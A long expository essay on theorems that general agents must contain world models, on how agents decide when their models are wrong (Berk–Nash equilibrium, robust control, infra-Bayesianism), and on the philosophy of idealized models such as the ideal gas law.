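Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem is much weaker than the title of their paper. Richens, Abel and colleagues explain in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that the theorem shows, under strong assumptions, that an agent making its surroundings as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby interpreted this fixed response as a model, but it can be the same in every state. For example, a ball in a bowl rolls to the bottom and stays there without intervention, so a regulator that always does nothing would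 count as a model of the ball.

### Bets that reveal probabilities

Richens and colleagues proved a more informative theorem about agents that can pursue many goals. A goal here is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, and its depth is the number of subgoals. A goal can also allow several alternative sequences, any one of which counts as success. The theorem assumes that the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent on every goal up to depth n. It also assumes that the world has a finite number of states, which the agent can see, and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent can get from any state to any other.

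Suppose an experimenter wants to learn, only from a robot's choices, how likely a sticky door is to open when the robot pushes it. The experimenter tells the robot to push the door 100 times and lets it bet that the door will open either at most r times or more than r times. The robot's first move shows which bet it has chosen. If the true probability is 30 per cent, a perfect agent bets on "more than r" when r is 29 or less and on "at most r" when r is 30 or more, so the experimenter can infer the probability from the value of r at which the agent switches.

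An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but not by much if it usually succeeds. Richens and colleagues proved that the estimate P̂ of a true probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Each push adds two subgoals, reaching the door and getting the required result, and the first move adds one, so a bet on 100 pushes has depth 201. If the robot succeeds at least half as often as the best agent on every goal of that depth, we can estimate the door's 30 per cent probability from the robot's choices to within 6.5 percentage points. If the robot is equally competent at a hundred times that depth, we can estimate it to within 0.65 points.

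The bound is much looser, in relative terms, for rare events. If the door opens once in 1,000 pushes, even a perfect agent at depth 201 reveals the probability only to within 0.3 percentage points, which is three times the probability itself. Such an agent doesn't need to know whether the door ever opens. An agent whose goals all concern the next state reveals nothing about the probabilities, even if it always chooses the best action, because to choose between two doors it only has to know which is more likely to open.

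To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random world with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on random journeys through it. Agents trained on longer journeys could handle deeper goals. As the goal depth n increased, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

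The theorem also suggests how much memory a generally competent agent needs. For a world of this size, a table listing every probability as a whole percentage takes up to about 7,200 bits. If the whole table can be recovered from an agent's choices, the agent must hold at least as much information as the table, in some form.

### Competence on average

Real agents fail badly at some tasks, and many choose their actions partly at random. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, allowed for both by requiring only that an agent's regret be low on average over a set of bets. Regret here is the fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible.

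In an either-or bet, the better side wins with probability ½ + m and the worse side with probability ½ − m, where m is the margin. An agent that picks the worse side with probability w reduces its chance of winning by 2mw. Dividing this by the best possible chance gives

regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

When the margin m is 0.25, the regret is two thirds of w, the rate of wrong choices. An agent with a regret of 2 per cent on bets with at least this margin therefore chooses wrongly at most 3 per cent of the time. If the 2 per cent is an average that also includes closer bets, and only half of the bets have at least this margin, the limit for that half doubles to 6 per cent.

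Nayebi used this result to bound the average error in the recovered probabilities. If the average regret is 2 per cent and each bet covers n attempts, the average error is at most about 1.73/√n + 0.03, which is about 20 percentage points for 100 attempts and 4.7 points for 10,000. More attempts shrink the first term, but the 0.03 shrinks only if the agent's regret falls. In Richens's theorem, greater depth alone can make the error arbitrarily small, because the agent has to do reasonably well on every goal.

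An agent can also have low average regret while knowing little about its world. Most transitions in a large world are rare or impossible, so an agent can do well by betting that none of them will happen. When each bet covers many attempts, this strategy gives an average regret of about 5 per cent in a world of 20 states, but only 0.1 per cent in a world of 1,000. An average regret of 2 per cent is therefore evidence that an agent knows something about the smaller world, but it isn't evidence of knowledge in the larger one.

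Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended Richens's theorem to agents that choose at random. The extension requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that knows nothing can toss a coin on every either-or bet and still succeed at least half as often as the best agent.

Cifuentes also showed that simpler bets are enough for agents that don't choose at random. For example, a robot might choose between betting that a door will open on the next push and betting that it will stay shut for three pushes in a row. If a perfect agent prefers the first bet, the door's probability p of opening on each push is at least about 32 per cent, the value at which p = (1 − p)³. With such bets, the error falls roughly in proportion to log n/n, which is faster than 1/√n.

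Cifuentes also shows that an agent's bets reveal the probabilities even if every state of the world looks the same to it. The goals have no deadline, so the agent can wander at random until it has pushed the door 100 times, without ever noticing the door. Its only real decision is which side of the bet to take, which requires knowing how likely the door is to open. Cifuentes points out that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking time. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, it would not need to know the underlying world at all.

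### What memory has to hold

Nayebi's results for agents with a limited view concern only observations. In each test, the agent bets on whether a given series of actions will lead to a given observation. Suppose a robot faces a closed cupboard that looks the same in two histories. In one, it saw someone put a parcel inside, and in the other, it saw someone take the parcel out. If the robot's memory is also the same in both, it must bet the same way on what it will see when it opens the door, and it will probably lose in one of them.

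Low regret therefore limits how often a memory can merge histories that need opposite bets. If an examiner draws pairs of histories and tests at random, and the average regret is 2 per cent, then at most 6 per cent of draws can involve merged histories that need opposite bets with margins of 0.25 or more.

These bets don't require the robot to represent exact probabilities, because it will bet on finding the parcel whether the chance is 60 or 90 per cent. Nayebi showed that an examiner can recover the probability by letting the agent choose between the bet and lotteries with known odds. With ten lotteries and an average regret of 1 per cent, the typical error is at most 15 percentage points.

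In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) studied agents that might be in any of several worlds and aren't told which. They proved that if two worlds require different actions in the same state, an agent that performs well enough in both must reach that state with a different distribution of memory states in each world. Their test world is a corridor that ends in a fork, with a goal at the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In half the episodes, the controls for up and down are swapped.

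A program with no memory reached the right goal only 19 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected from picking an arm at random, because it often failed to leave the fork before time ran out. A program that received its last few steps as input succeeded 88 per cent of the time, and two programs with recurrent networks succeeded 75 and 78 per cent of the time. A memoryless program that received a label saying whether the controls were swapped always succeeded. But a recurrent program with the same label succeeded only 78 per cent of the time, so the recurrent programs' failures may have come more from training than from missing information.

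When the programs first reached the fork, a simple classifier could not predict from their internal states whether the controls were swapped. After they had tried one arm and come back, the classifier was right at least 97 per cent of the time for the programs with memory, and still at chance for the one without. The theorem implies that an agent in this world must remember one bit, but not that it must remember differences between worlds that never change the best action, such as the colour of the walls.

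To forecast every observation exactly in a world where it can act, an agent would need to distinguish that world's causal states. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for future observations whatever actions the agent takes next. In 2025 Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri found that the smallest model of such a world is not the most interpretable one. The compact code that networks learned for a quantum process suggests how this can happen, because its numbers were not probabilities of any states a person could name.

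### Only what the goals test

The results about dropping detail are consistent with those about keeping it, because in both cases how much an agent must represent depends on the range of its tasks. Grimm and colleagues found that a model can leave out whatever the chosen policies and functions don't test, and that testing everything leaves only the true model. Richens and colleagues started from an agent that passes a wide range of tests and recovered the true model from its choices. Nayebi accepts that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. A robot that only delivers parcels to one floor may therefore need to know very little about the building.

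The "true model" in these theorems describes a world that someone has already coarse-grained. If a goal involves an open door, the agent must know how likely the door is to open, but it doesn't have to represent the door's molecules. The theorems for fully visible worlds also assume that the chosen states form a Markov process, but coarse states often don't, as in the example of the urn with a sticky ball. If a door sticks more in damp weather and the states don't include the weather, there is no single probability of the door opening that the bets could reveal.

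A more practical doubt is whether useful agents ever face the tests the proof relies on. Nobody trains a robot on goals such as pushing a door 100 times and having it open no more than 30 times. Ordinary tasks reveal less. In one of Richens's examples, a robot can either repair a machine or fetch an engineer, and its choice shows only which option it treats as more likely to work. Richens and colleagues reply that their proof uses a small fraction of all possible goals, and that many other sets of tasks would probably do as well. That is plausible, but they have not shown that any set of everyday tasks would be enough, and even the small fraction comes to roughly 200,000 bets for 20 states, 5 actions and 100 attempts per bet.

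Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, meaning that no method of training can produce one that hasn't learned how its world works. This is correct for the goals in the theorem, but the theorem shows only that the agent's choices contain the information, and they acknowledge that the agent may not use it to plan. An enormous table of correct choices would also satisfy the theorem, though it would use a small memory very inefficiently.

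### What recent agents keep

Designers currently decide what a model keeps by choosing what to train it on. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term "world model" for systems as different as video generators and learned simulators, which may represent different parts of the world at different levels of detail.

Agents based on language models usually keep a full record of their observations and actions and reread it before each step. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, replaced this record with a short summary. After each step, a small program updates the summary using the previous summary, the last action and the new observation. They searched for good programs by having a language model propose changes and keeping those that shortened the agent's input without reducing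 its success too much.

Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on household chores and science experiments described in text. The summaries reduced the average input by up to 71 per cent for the chores and 57 per cent for the experiments. Success rates were 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full record (95 per cent confidence interval −1.8 to +5.3), so the shortened input did little or no harm. They required the agent to succeed about as often as before but let it act differently, which allows a shorter summary. They looked for summaries that suit one fixed agent and its tasks, so the agent might need some of the discarded details for a new kind of task.

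Huang and colleagues found that the detail a planner needs also depends on the length of its actions. A driver who plans turn by turn must track the current lane, but one who has a skill such as "drive to the shop" only needs to know roughly where the car is. The researchers extended bisimulation from single actions to skills and proved that joining short skills into longer ones never requires finer states and may allow coarser ones.

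They then trained planners for a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, using skills lasting 5 to 20 time steps, and added noise to limit the information in the planner's state. As the limit tightened, planners with short skills began to fail first. One planner with 20-step skills carried about 56 bits in its state, compared with 121 bits for one with 5-step skills and less noise. Yet the robot's position was easier to recover from the smaller state (R² of 0.98 against 0.90). At equal numbers of bits, planners with longer skills kept more information about position and less about joint angles and speeds.

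The robot still uses those details, however. The planner can ignore them because the part of the program that moves the legs to carry out each skill receives all 29 measurements at every step, including the joint speeds.

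## A decision-maker who knows the model is wrong

Unlike the robot's planner, most agents have no backup for the details they leave out, so their models will sometimes give the wrong probabilities. An agent that knows this has to decide how far to trust its model.

Suppose an agent can take a bet that either gains 1 point or loses 4, and its model puts the chance of losing at 10 per cent. The bet is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 points on average. If the true chance of losing is 20 per cent, the bet is worth nothing on average, and above that the agent should decline.

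### Where ordinary learning ends up

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk showed that if an agent updates by Bayes' rule and none of its models is true, then under certain conditions its belief settles, as it gains experience, on the models closest to the truth in relative entropy.

Suppose the bet loses 25 per cent of the time, but the agent considers only two possible figures, 10 per cent and 50 per cent. The relative entropy is 0.13 bits for the 10 per cent model and 0.19 bits for the 50 per cent model, so each result shifts the odds towards 10 per cent by about 0.056 bits on average. After 200 results, the shift is typically about 11 bits, or odds of more than 2,000 to 1.

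The agent is now almost certain that the bet is worth 0.5 points, so it takes the bet every time and loses an average of 0.25 points. The 50 per cent model is further from the truth, but an agent that believed it would have declined the bet. Relative entropy measures how well a model predicts the results, but the right decision depends only on whether the chance of losing is above 20 per cent.

Berk's result also requires a source with stable statistics. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) describes a coin that lands heads once, tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on. The forecasts of an agent that assumes a fixed bias never settle. At the end of each long run of heads, it gives heads a probability of about two thirds, just before an even longer run of tails.

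### Errors that actions keep alive

An agent's actions affect which data it sees. Esponda and Pouzo (2014) extended Berk's result to allow for this in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each agent acts optimally given its beliefs, and it puts probability only on those of its models that are closest to the truth in relative entropy, averaged over the situations its own behaviour produces. Esponda and Pouzo proved that if such learners' behaviour settles down, it does so at one of these equilibria.

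In one example, an instructor watches a student perform, gives praise or criticism, and watches the student perform again. The two performances are independent, so an unusually good or bad one tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The instructor doesn't realise this and attributes the change to the feedback.

An instructor who praises above-average performances and criticises the rest will find that criticised students improve by 0.8 standard deviations on average, while praised students get worse by the same amount. Criticism then seems worthwhile even for fairly good students. Suppose unfair feedback harms the instructor's reputation by twice the performance's distance from average. The instructor will start to criticise students up to 0.8 standard deviations above average. This changes the data, which raises the cutoff further until it settles at about 0.88. The instructor now criticises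 81 per cent of students and praises only excellent performances. Nine in ten of those are followed by a worse one, which looks like overwhelming evidence that praise does harm.

A decision-maker may also fail to settle on one action. Esponda and Pouzo describe a monopolist who sells 34 units at a price of 2 but only 2 units at a price of 10. The monopolist considers a limited range of straight-line demand curves, none of which fits both sales figures. From sales at the low price, it infers that it would sell 10 units at the high price, for a revenue of 100 instead of 68, but from sales at the high price, it infers that the low price would bring in more. In the only equilibrium, the monopolist charges the high price one time in 36.

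A false model can still lead to the right action. Suppose a worker who earns 50,000 pays 12,500 in tax and would pay half of any further income in tax. If she thinks all income is taxed at the same rate, she will take that rate to be 25 per cent and work too much. If she instead fits a straight line to the tax due on incomes near 50,000, her model will still be false, because the true schedule is curved, but the line's slope will be 50 per cent, so she will work the right amount.

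### An opponent who distorts the odds

None of these people suspects that their model is wrong. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a rule for people who do. They based it on robust control, a branch of engineering for designing controllers that work even when a machine differs from its specification.

The decision-maker imagines an opponent who can replace the model's probabilities q(s) with worse ones, p(s). To stop the opponent from choosing absurd probabilities, the rule charges a price θ for each unit of relative entropy, measured in natural logarithms. The value of an action with utilities U(s) is the lowest total the opponent can achieve:

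V = min over p of { Σ p(s) U(s) + θ Σ p(s) ln[p(s)/q(s)] }.

At the minimum, moving a little probability from one outcome to another cannot change the total. This means that U(s) + θ ln[p(s)/q(s)] must be the same for every outcome, so

p(s) = q(s) exp(−U(s)/θ) / Z,

where Z = Σ q(s) exp(−U(s)/θ). Substituting this into the total cancels the utilities and leaves

V = −θ ln Σ q(s) exp(−U(s)/θ).

The opponent follows the same exponential rule as the commuter who is penalized for departing from habit, but with the opposite sign, so it shifts probability towards bad outcomes instead of good ones.

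For the bet with θ = 2, winning has a weight of 0.9 × e^(−0.5) = 0.546 and losing has a weight of 0.1 × e² = 0.739. The weights add up to 1.285, so the value is −2 ln 1.285, or about −0.50. The feared chance of losing is 0.739/1.285, or about 58 per cent.

| Price θ | Feared chance of losing | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 10% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 15% | 0.37 |
| 2 | 58% | −0.50 |
| Close to zero | Nearly 100% | Nearly −4 |

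Declining is worth zero, so the agent takes the bet only if θ is above about 3.3. *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (Christensen, 2019) describes a closely related rule that limits the opponent to models within a fixed relative entropy of the original, instead of imposing a penalty. θ then measures how much the agent would gain from a slightly tighter limit.

### How much doubt is reasonable

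The penalty θ has no obvious value. Hansen and Sargent, in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, connect it to detection-error probabilities, which measure how hard it is to tell two models apart. Suppose someone picks whichever of the original and feared models fits the available data better. The detection-error probability is the chance of picking the wrong one, averaged over the cases where each model is true. If it is close to one half, the data hardly count against the feared model. If it is close to zero, the agent would already have seen signs of the feared model in the data were it true.

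After only ten results of the bet, an agent would confuse a 10 per cent chance of losing with a 58 per cent chance about 4 per cent of the time. It therefore has little reason to set θ at 2, which would make it fear the 58 per cent chance. When θ is 10, it fears a 15 per cent chance, which it would confuse with 10 per cent about 40 per cent of the time after ten results and still about 20 per cent of the time after a hundred.

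For a bell-shaped quantity whose mean might be wrong by w standard deviations, the error rate after T observations is

Φ(−|w|√T / 2),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, an online economics lecture, applies this to 235 quarters of American consumption, which grew by an average of 0.495 per cent a quarter with a standard deviation of 0.5. An error rate of 10 per cent corresponds to a w of about 0.17. A household that accepts this standard can reasonably fear that consumption grows by about 1.65 per cent a year instead of 2, but not that it is in long-term decline.

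Setting the error rate is also safer than setting θ directly, because the same θ can mean very different amounts of doubt in different models. If consumption returns to its trend after a shock, a bad quarter does less lasting harm, so the opponent gains less by making one more likely. In QuantEcon's example, getting the same error rate then requires a θ about a fifth as large as when consumption does not return to its trend.

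People's choices do not show whether they doubt their model, because the formula for V also describes someone who trusts the model completely but dislikes risk. The high returns on shares seemed to require an implausibly strong dislike of risk, and economists have used this equivalence to reinterpret them as a sign of modest doubts about growth. In the simplest version of QuantEcon's example, though, the doubts needed to match those returns are not so modest. People with 235 quarters of data would mistake the model they fear for the original only about 3 per cent of the time.

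### Doubt among models and doubt about them all

An agent may have several models and suspect that all of them are false. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, separate doubt about which listed model is best from doubt about the whole list. They call the listed models "structured", because a theory or other evidence supports each one. The opponent can choose any of these models without charge, but must pay to move away from the list:

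V = min over q in the list, and over p, of { Σ p(s) U(s) + θ Σ p(s) ln[p(s)/q(s)] }.

Suppose the agent's models put the chance of losing the bet anywhere from 10 to 15 per cent. The two kinds of doubt then lower the bet's value separately:

| Models on the list | Trusts the list | Doubts the list (θ = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 10% to 15% chance of losing | 0.25 | 0.07 |

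Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive this rule from conditions on a cautious person's preferences. If one action has a higher robust value than another under every listed model, the person prefers it. If the ranking depends on the model, the person prefers the action whose lowest robust value is higher.

An agent can also trust each model but doubt the probabilities it assigns to them. Hansen and Sargent (2023), in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, argue that earlier axioms for the multiplier formula describe this kind of doubt, although economists had used them to justify caution about the models themselves. The distinction matters because reconsidering the probabilities cannot correct for something that every model leaves out.

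### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

All these rules start from at least one complete set of probabilities for a world too large to model exactly. Infra-Bayesianism instead lets each hypothesis leave part of the world unspecified. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, and a co-author who writes as Diffractor introduced the idea in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020).

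An ordinary hypothesis gives one probability distribution over outcomes for each action. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis h gives a set of distributions, h(x), for each action x. The set must be convex, which means that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in it. A household robot might have precise probabilities for how a cup will slide across a table, but only a wide range for what the people in the room will do. In the simplest version of the theory, the value of an action is its lowest expected reward,

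v_h(x) = min over P in h(x) of E_P[reward],

and an agent that knows h is true picks the action with the highest v_h(x).

One hypothesis about the bet might be that the chance of losing always stays between 5 and 15 per cent, but can change from one bet to the next for any reason. This can be true even if a very complicated process determines the exact chance each time. The lowest expected reward within this range is 0.25 points, so an agent that knew only this range would take the bet.

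Usually the agent has to learn which hypothesis is true. Its regret after T rounds is

R = T × V* − expected total reward,

where V* is the highest value any action has under the true hypothesis. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved limits on this regret for a broad class of problems. For suitable hypotheses, it grows only in proportion to √T, so a hundred times as many rounds cut the guaranteed limit on the average shortfall per round to a tenth. This holds even if the world responds to the agent's past actions and always chooses the worst distribution the true hypothesis allows.

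A bounded agent must also be able to carry out the calculation. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found an efficient method for cases where the rewards and the constraints on average outcomes are linear. Its regret grows at nearly the best possible rate. They also showed that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so these probably have no efficient method.

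A simpler learner in the same paper shows how the method works. It starts with a hypothesis that allows only a very narrow range of average outcomes, and it tries any action the hypothesis doesn't cover. Otherwise, it picks the action with the best worst case, repeats it for a block of rounds, and widens the range if the block's average falls outside it. Because the range starts narrow, the learner tends to expect the worst case to be better than it is. It is therefore optimistic about which hypothesis is true, even though it assumes the worst outcome that hypothesis allows.

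### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

An agent that always prepares for the worst can miss good opportunities. The regret guarantee partly addresses this problem, because more than one hypothesis can be true. If the chance of losing the bet stays between 5 and 15 per cent, it also stays between 0 and 50 per cent. The wider hypothesis guarantees only the zero points from declining. But Appel and Kosoy (2025) explain in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that a learner with low regret under every hypothesis will do about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. Here that is the narrower one, so the learner would average at least about 0.25 points.

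This reply works only if the agent has a useful hypothesis that is true. If its only true hypothesis is that anything can happen, the guarantee is worthless. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, similarly warn that allowing too many ways for a model to be wrong may leave little of value to say about the decision.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) measures how much reward an agent loses by being pessimistic in a simple game. The agent chose repeatedly between two levers, one with a 30 per cent chance of giving 1 point and the other with a 70 per cent chance. In "risky" worlds, the second lever also had a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent learned which lever gave points more often, but it did not assign a probability to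 the world being risky and instead prepared for the worse case.

When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6 points, equivalent to pulling the dangerous lever once. A Bayesian agent that initially believed only 1 per cent of worlds were risky had a median regret of 609.6. When 99 per cent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent chose the worse lever in nearly all of the 100 rounds and had a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct starting belief.

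The infra-Bayesian agent's large advantage in risky worlds came from giving the Bayesian agent an extremely wrong starting belief. With the correct starting belief, the Bayesian agent did exactly as well. Preparing for the worst is like buying insurance, and its value depends on how wrong the agent's probabilities might be and how much harm a mistake would do.

In another of their tests, one lever paid out with a probability between 30 and 70 per cent and the other with a probability between 40 and 80 per cent, and both probabilities could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second lever, and would have kept doing so however often the first paid better. Aryal and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that an adversary could make the first lever look attractive and then lower its payout. That is a good reason if there may be an adversary, but otherwise a poor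 reason to ignore a lever that has paid well for years. An agent with the added hypothesis that the first lever always pays at least 60 per cent of the time could learn to use it.

Pessimism is most useful when something in the world can predict what the agent will do. In Gelb's example, a questioner has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and asks one of them. The agent gains $1.10 for a correct answer and loses $1 for a wrong one, so it would profit on average if the question were picked at random. But a questioner who knows both the true answers and what the agent would say can pick a question the agent will get wrong, if there is one. There is one three times in four, so the agent loses an average of 47.5 cents. A pessimistic agent, which considers every way the questioner might choose, will decline to answer. A Bayesian agent could also decline, but only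 if its hypotheses included such a questioner.

### Which errors did the coarse-graining cause?

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues quote the statistician George Box's advice to look for what is importantly wrong with a model: "It is inappropriate to be concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad." A penalty based on relative entropy measures how hard an error would be to detect, but not how likely the model's omissions are to cause that error.

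Suppose the agent's 10 per cent chance of losing is an average over two kinds of weather. The bet loses 2 per cent of the time on calm days, which are three days in four, and 34 per cent of the time on stormy ones. During a long storm, the agent would lose an average of 0.7 points per bet. To plan for a 34 per cent chance of losing instead of 10 per cent, the agent must allow for a model error of 0.3 bits of relative entropy. It would need the same allowance if the 10 per cent came from a thoroughly tested roulette wheel, where no hidden condition could produce such an error.

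Adjusting θ does not solve this. A θ of 3.3 happens to give a feared chance of 34 per cent for this bet. If the agent doubles the stakes, the same θ gives a feared chance of 70 per cent, although the storms are no worse.

Relative entropy is also infinite for any alternative model that gives positive probability to an event the original model rules out, so the opponent cannot introduce such an event. If the agent's coarse model has no state in which the other party refuses to pay, no value of θ will make the agent prepare for a refusal. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' general rule allows other measures of distance that avoid this problem, but someone has to choose which one to use.

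An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe the omitted weather more directly, as a chance of losing anywhere between 2 and 34 per cent. But this range doesn't reflect how uncommon storms are, so an agent that relied on it alone would decline a bet worth 0.5 points on average. Appel and Kosoy criticise most earlier work on learning with sets of probabilities for considering only sets that surround a central model at a fixed distance. An agent that can compare its coarse model with more detailed records can instead measure how large the model's errors are and how long they last. Weather forecasters do this when they add persistent noise to a parametrization.

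## The ideal gas and other useful false models

A decision-maker who doubts a model tries to limit the harm that its errors can do. Scientists, however, often keep using a model they know to be false even when they have a more accurate one. The example that philosophers discuss most is the ideal gas law,

PV = nRT,

where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, T its absolute temperature, n the amount of gas in moles, and R a constant that is the same for every gas. The law would be exactly true of a gas whose molecules took up no room and exerted no forces on one another, but no such gas exists.

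In 1873 Johannes van der Waals corrected both assumptions. For one mole of gas, his equation is

P = RT/(V − b) − a/V².

Here b corrects for the volume of the molecules and a for the attraction between them, and both vary from gas to gas. For carbon dioxide at 300 K in a 1-litre container, the correction for volume raises the pressure by 1.1 bar and the correction for attraction lowers it by 3.6 bar. The ideal gas law therefore gives a pressure about 11 per cent above the van der Waals value. In 25 litres, where the molecules are much further apart, the excess is only about 0.4 per cent.

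| Volume of one mole at 300 K | Ideal gas law, any gas | Van der Waals, carbon dioxide | Van der Waals, helium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 litre | 24.9 bar | 22.4 bar | 25.5 bar |
| 25 litres | 0.998 bar | 0.994 bar | 0.999 bar |

Several philosophers think that someone who can use the van der Waals equation may have reasons besides saving effort to use the simpler ideal gas law.

### What the simpler law makes visible

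In 25 litres at the same temperature, a mole of carbon dioxide and a mole of helium have almost the same pressure, although a carbon dioxide molecule is 11 times as heavy. The ideal gas law makes this obvious because none of its constants depends on the gas.

Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, set out a standard derivation that explains why. If molecules take up no room and do not interact, each can be anywhere in the container, wherever the others are. The partition function Z, a sum over all possible states of the gas that gives less weight to those with more energy, is then

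Z = Vᴺ f(T)ᴺ

for N molecules. The pressure is kT times the rate at which ln Z grows with volume, which is NkT/V. Everything that distinguishes one kind of molecule from another, such as its mass, is in f(T). Since f(T) does not depend on volume, it has no effect on the pressure.

The van der Waals equation also implies that thin gases behave alike, but a reader has to notice that both of its corrections matter less as the volume V grows.

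### Leaving out, approximating and idealizing

An abstraction leaves something out without introducing anything false. The ideal gas law, for example, omits the colour of the container. The number of balls in an urn is also an abstraction, and in the ordinary urn it has exact dynamics of its own. An idealization is a deliberate false assumption that makes a model usable or illuminating, such as that molecules are points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of a frictionless skating rink.

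Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes an approximation, which is an inexact description of the real system, from an idealization, which is a second, imaginary system. When an object falls through a thin medium with little resistance, the formula v = gt is an approximation because it gives the object's early speed almost exactly. An imaginary object falling in a vacuum is an idealization, for which v = gt is exactly true.

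An approximation does not always correspond to an imaginary system. As a sphere grows, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches zero, so zero is a good approximation for an enormous sphere. But there can be no infinite sphere with that ratio, because its surface would have to be infinitely far from its centre, and every point in space is a finite distance from the centre.

### Falsehoods that lead to better models

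Ernan McMullin argued in 1985 that scientists can justify an idealization by later removing it. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) re-examines his example, Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom. Bohr applied Newton's mechanics to an electron that moves at almost 1 per cent of the speed of light. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity. His version explained fine details of hydrogen's spectrum that Bohr's could not, and it matched Bohr's results when the electron was slow. This suggests that Bohr's model succeeded because it was roughly right about the atom, not because it ignored relativity.

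Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan object that scientists do not start with a complete description and then simplify it, so they have none to return to. Luo and Chua accept this but reply that a less idealized model is enough. Sommerfeld's model of the atom still had a proton with no internal structure, but comparing it with Bohr's model showed where Bohr's could be trusted.

The van der Waals equation is less idealized than the ideal gas law, but it is still an idealization. For a mole of carbon dioxide at 300 K in about an eighth of a litre, it implies that compressing the gas lowers its pressure. The usual remedy, which Spagnesi describes in *Truth, Understanding, and Normativity in Scientific Models*, is to replace this part of the pressure-volume curve with a constant pressure, because a real gas would be turning into liquid.

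William Wimsatt saw false models as tools for finding truer ones. Potochnik's *Truth and Reality* lists uses for false models that include tracing errors to particular assumptions and providing an extreme case for comparison. The ideal gas law serves both purposes. Chemists divide the measured PV of a gas by nRT, which would give 1 for an ideal gas. The van der Waals equation gives a ratio of 0.90 for one mole of carbon dioxide in 1 litre at 300 K, and 1.02 for helium under the same conditions. A ratio below 1 means that attraction between molecules matters more than their size, and a ratio above 1 means the reverse. Spagnesi adds that nitrogen stays close to 1 at room temperature and moderate pressures but falls well below it at 173 K, when the molecules move more slowly and attraction affects them more.

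According to Spagnesi, this systematic comparison also distinguishes a useful false model from a lucky one, such as an astrological scheme that happened to produce correct explanations. The model doesn't have to be accurate for the comparison to work, since its errors provide the information.

### Falsehoods that mark what makes no difference

Michael Weisberg distinguished three kinds of idealization in 2007. Galilean idealization, the kind McMullin described, makes a problem manageable until scientists can do better. Minimalist idealization keeps only the main causes of a phenomenon. In multiple-models idealization, scientists keep several incompatible models because no single one serves every purpose. For example, physicists treat an atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid to estimate the energy that holds it together, but as a set of shells to explain why certain numbers of protons or neutrons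 make it unusually stable.

The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that modellers often have to give up accuracy to gain generality. For example, the van der Waals equation describes carbon dioxide better than the ideal gas law does, but only by using constants that don't fit other gases. Faster computers might remove the need for Galilean idealization, but they would not make one set of constants fit every gas.

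Michael Strevens developed a minimalist account, in which a false assumption marks something that makes no difference to the phenomenon being explained. His example is Boyle's law, which states that pressure times volume stays constant in a gas at a fixed temperature. Explanations of the law often assume that molecules never collide with one another, although a molecule in ordinary air collides billions of times a second. To test whether a cause makes a difference, Strevens removes it from an accurate causal model and checks whether the model still implies the phenomenon. The model still implies Boyle's law when collisions are removed, so an informed reader can infer from the false assumption that collisions are irrelevant to the law.

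Collisions between gas molecules do matter for some questions. Without them, perfume from a bottle opened at one end of a room would reach the other end in a few hundredths of a second. A false assumption can therefore mark a detail as irrelevant only to a particular question.

### Distortions that cannot be peeled off

McMullin and Strevens both treat a model's falsehoods as separable from the parts that explain. Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, argues that in many models the two cannot be separated. One of his examples is the lattice gas, in which point particles hop between the nodes of a hexagonal grid, each moving in one of six directions. If the particles meeting at a node have a total momentum of zero, they all turn by 60 degrees. No real fluid works like this, yet a large number of such particles reproduces many patterns of fluid flow.

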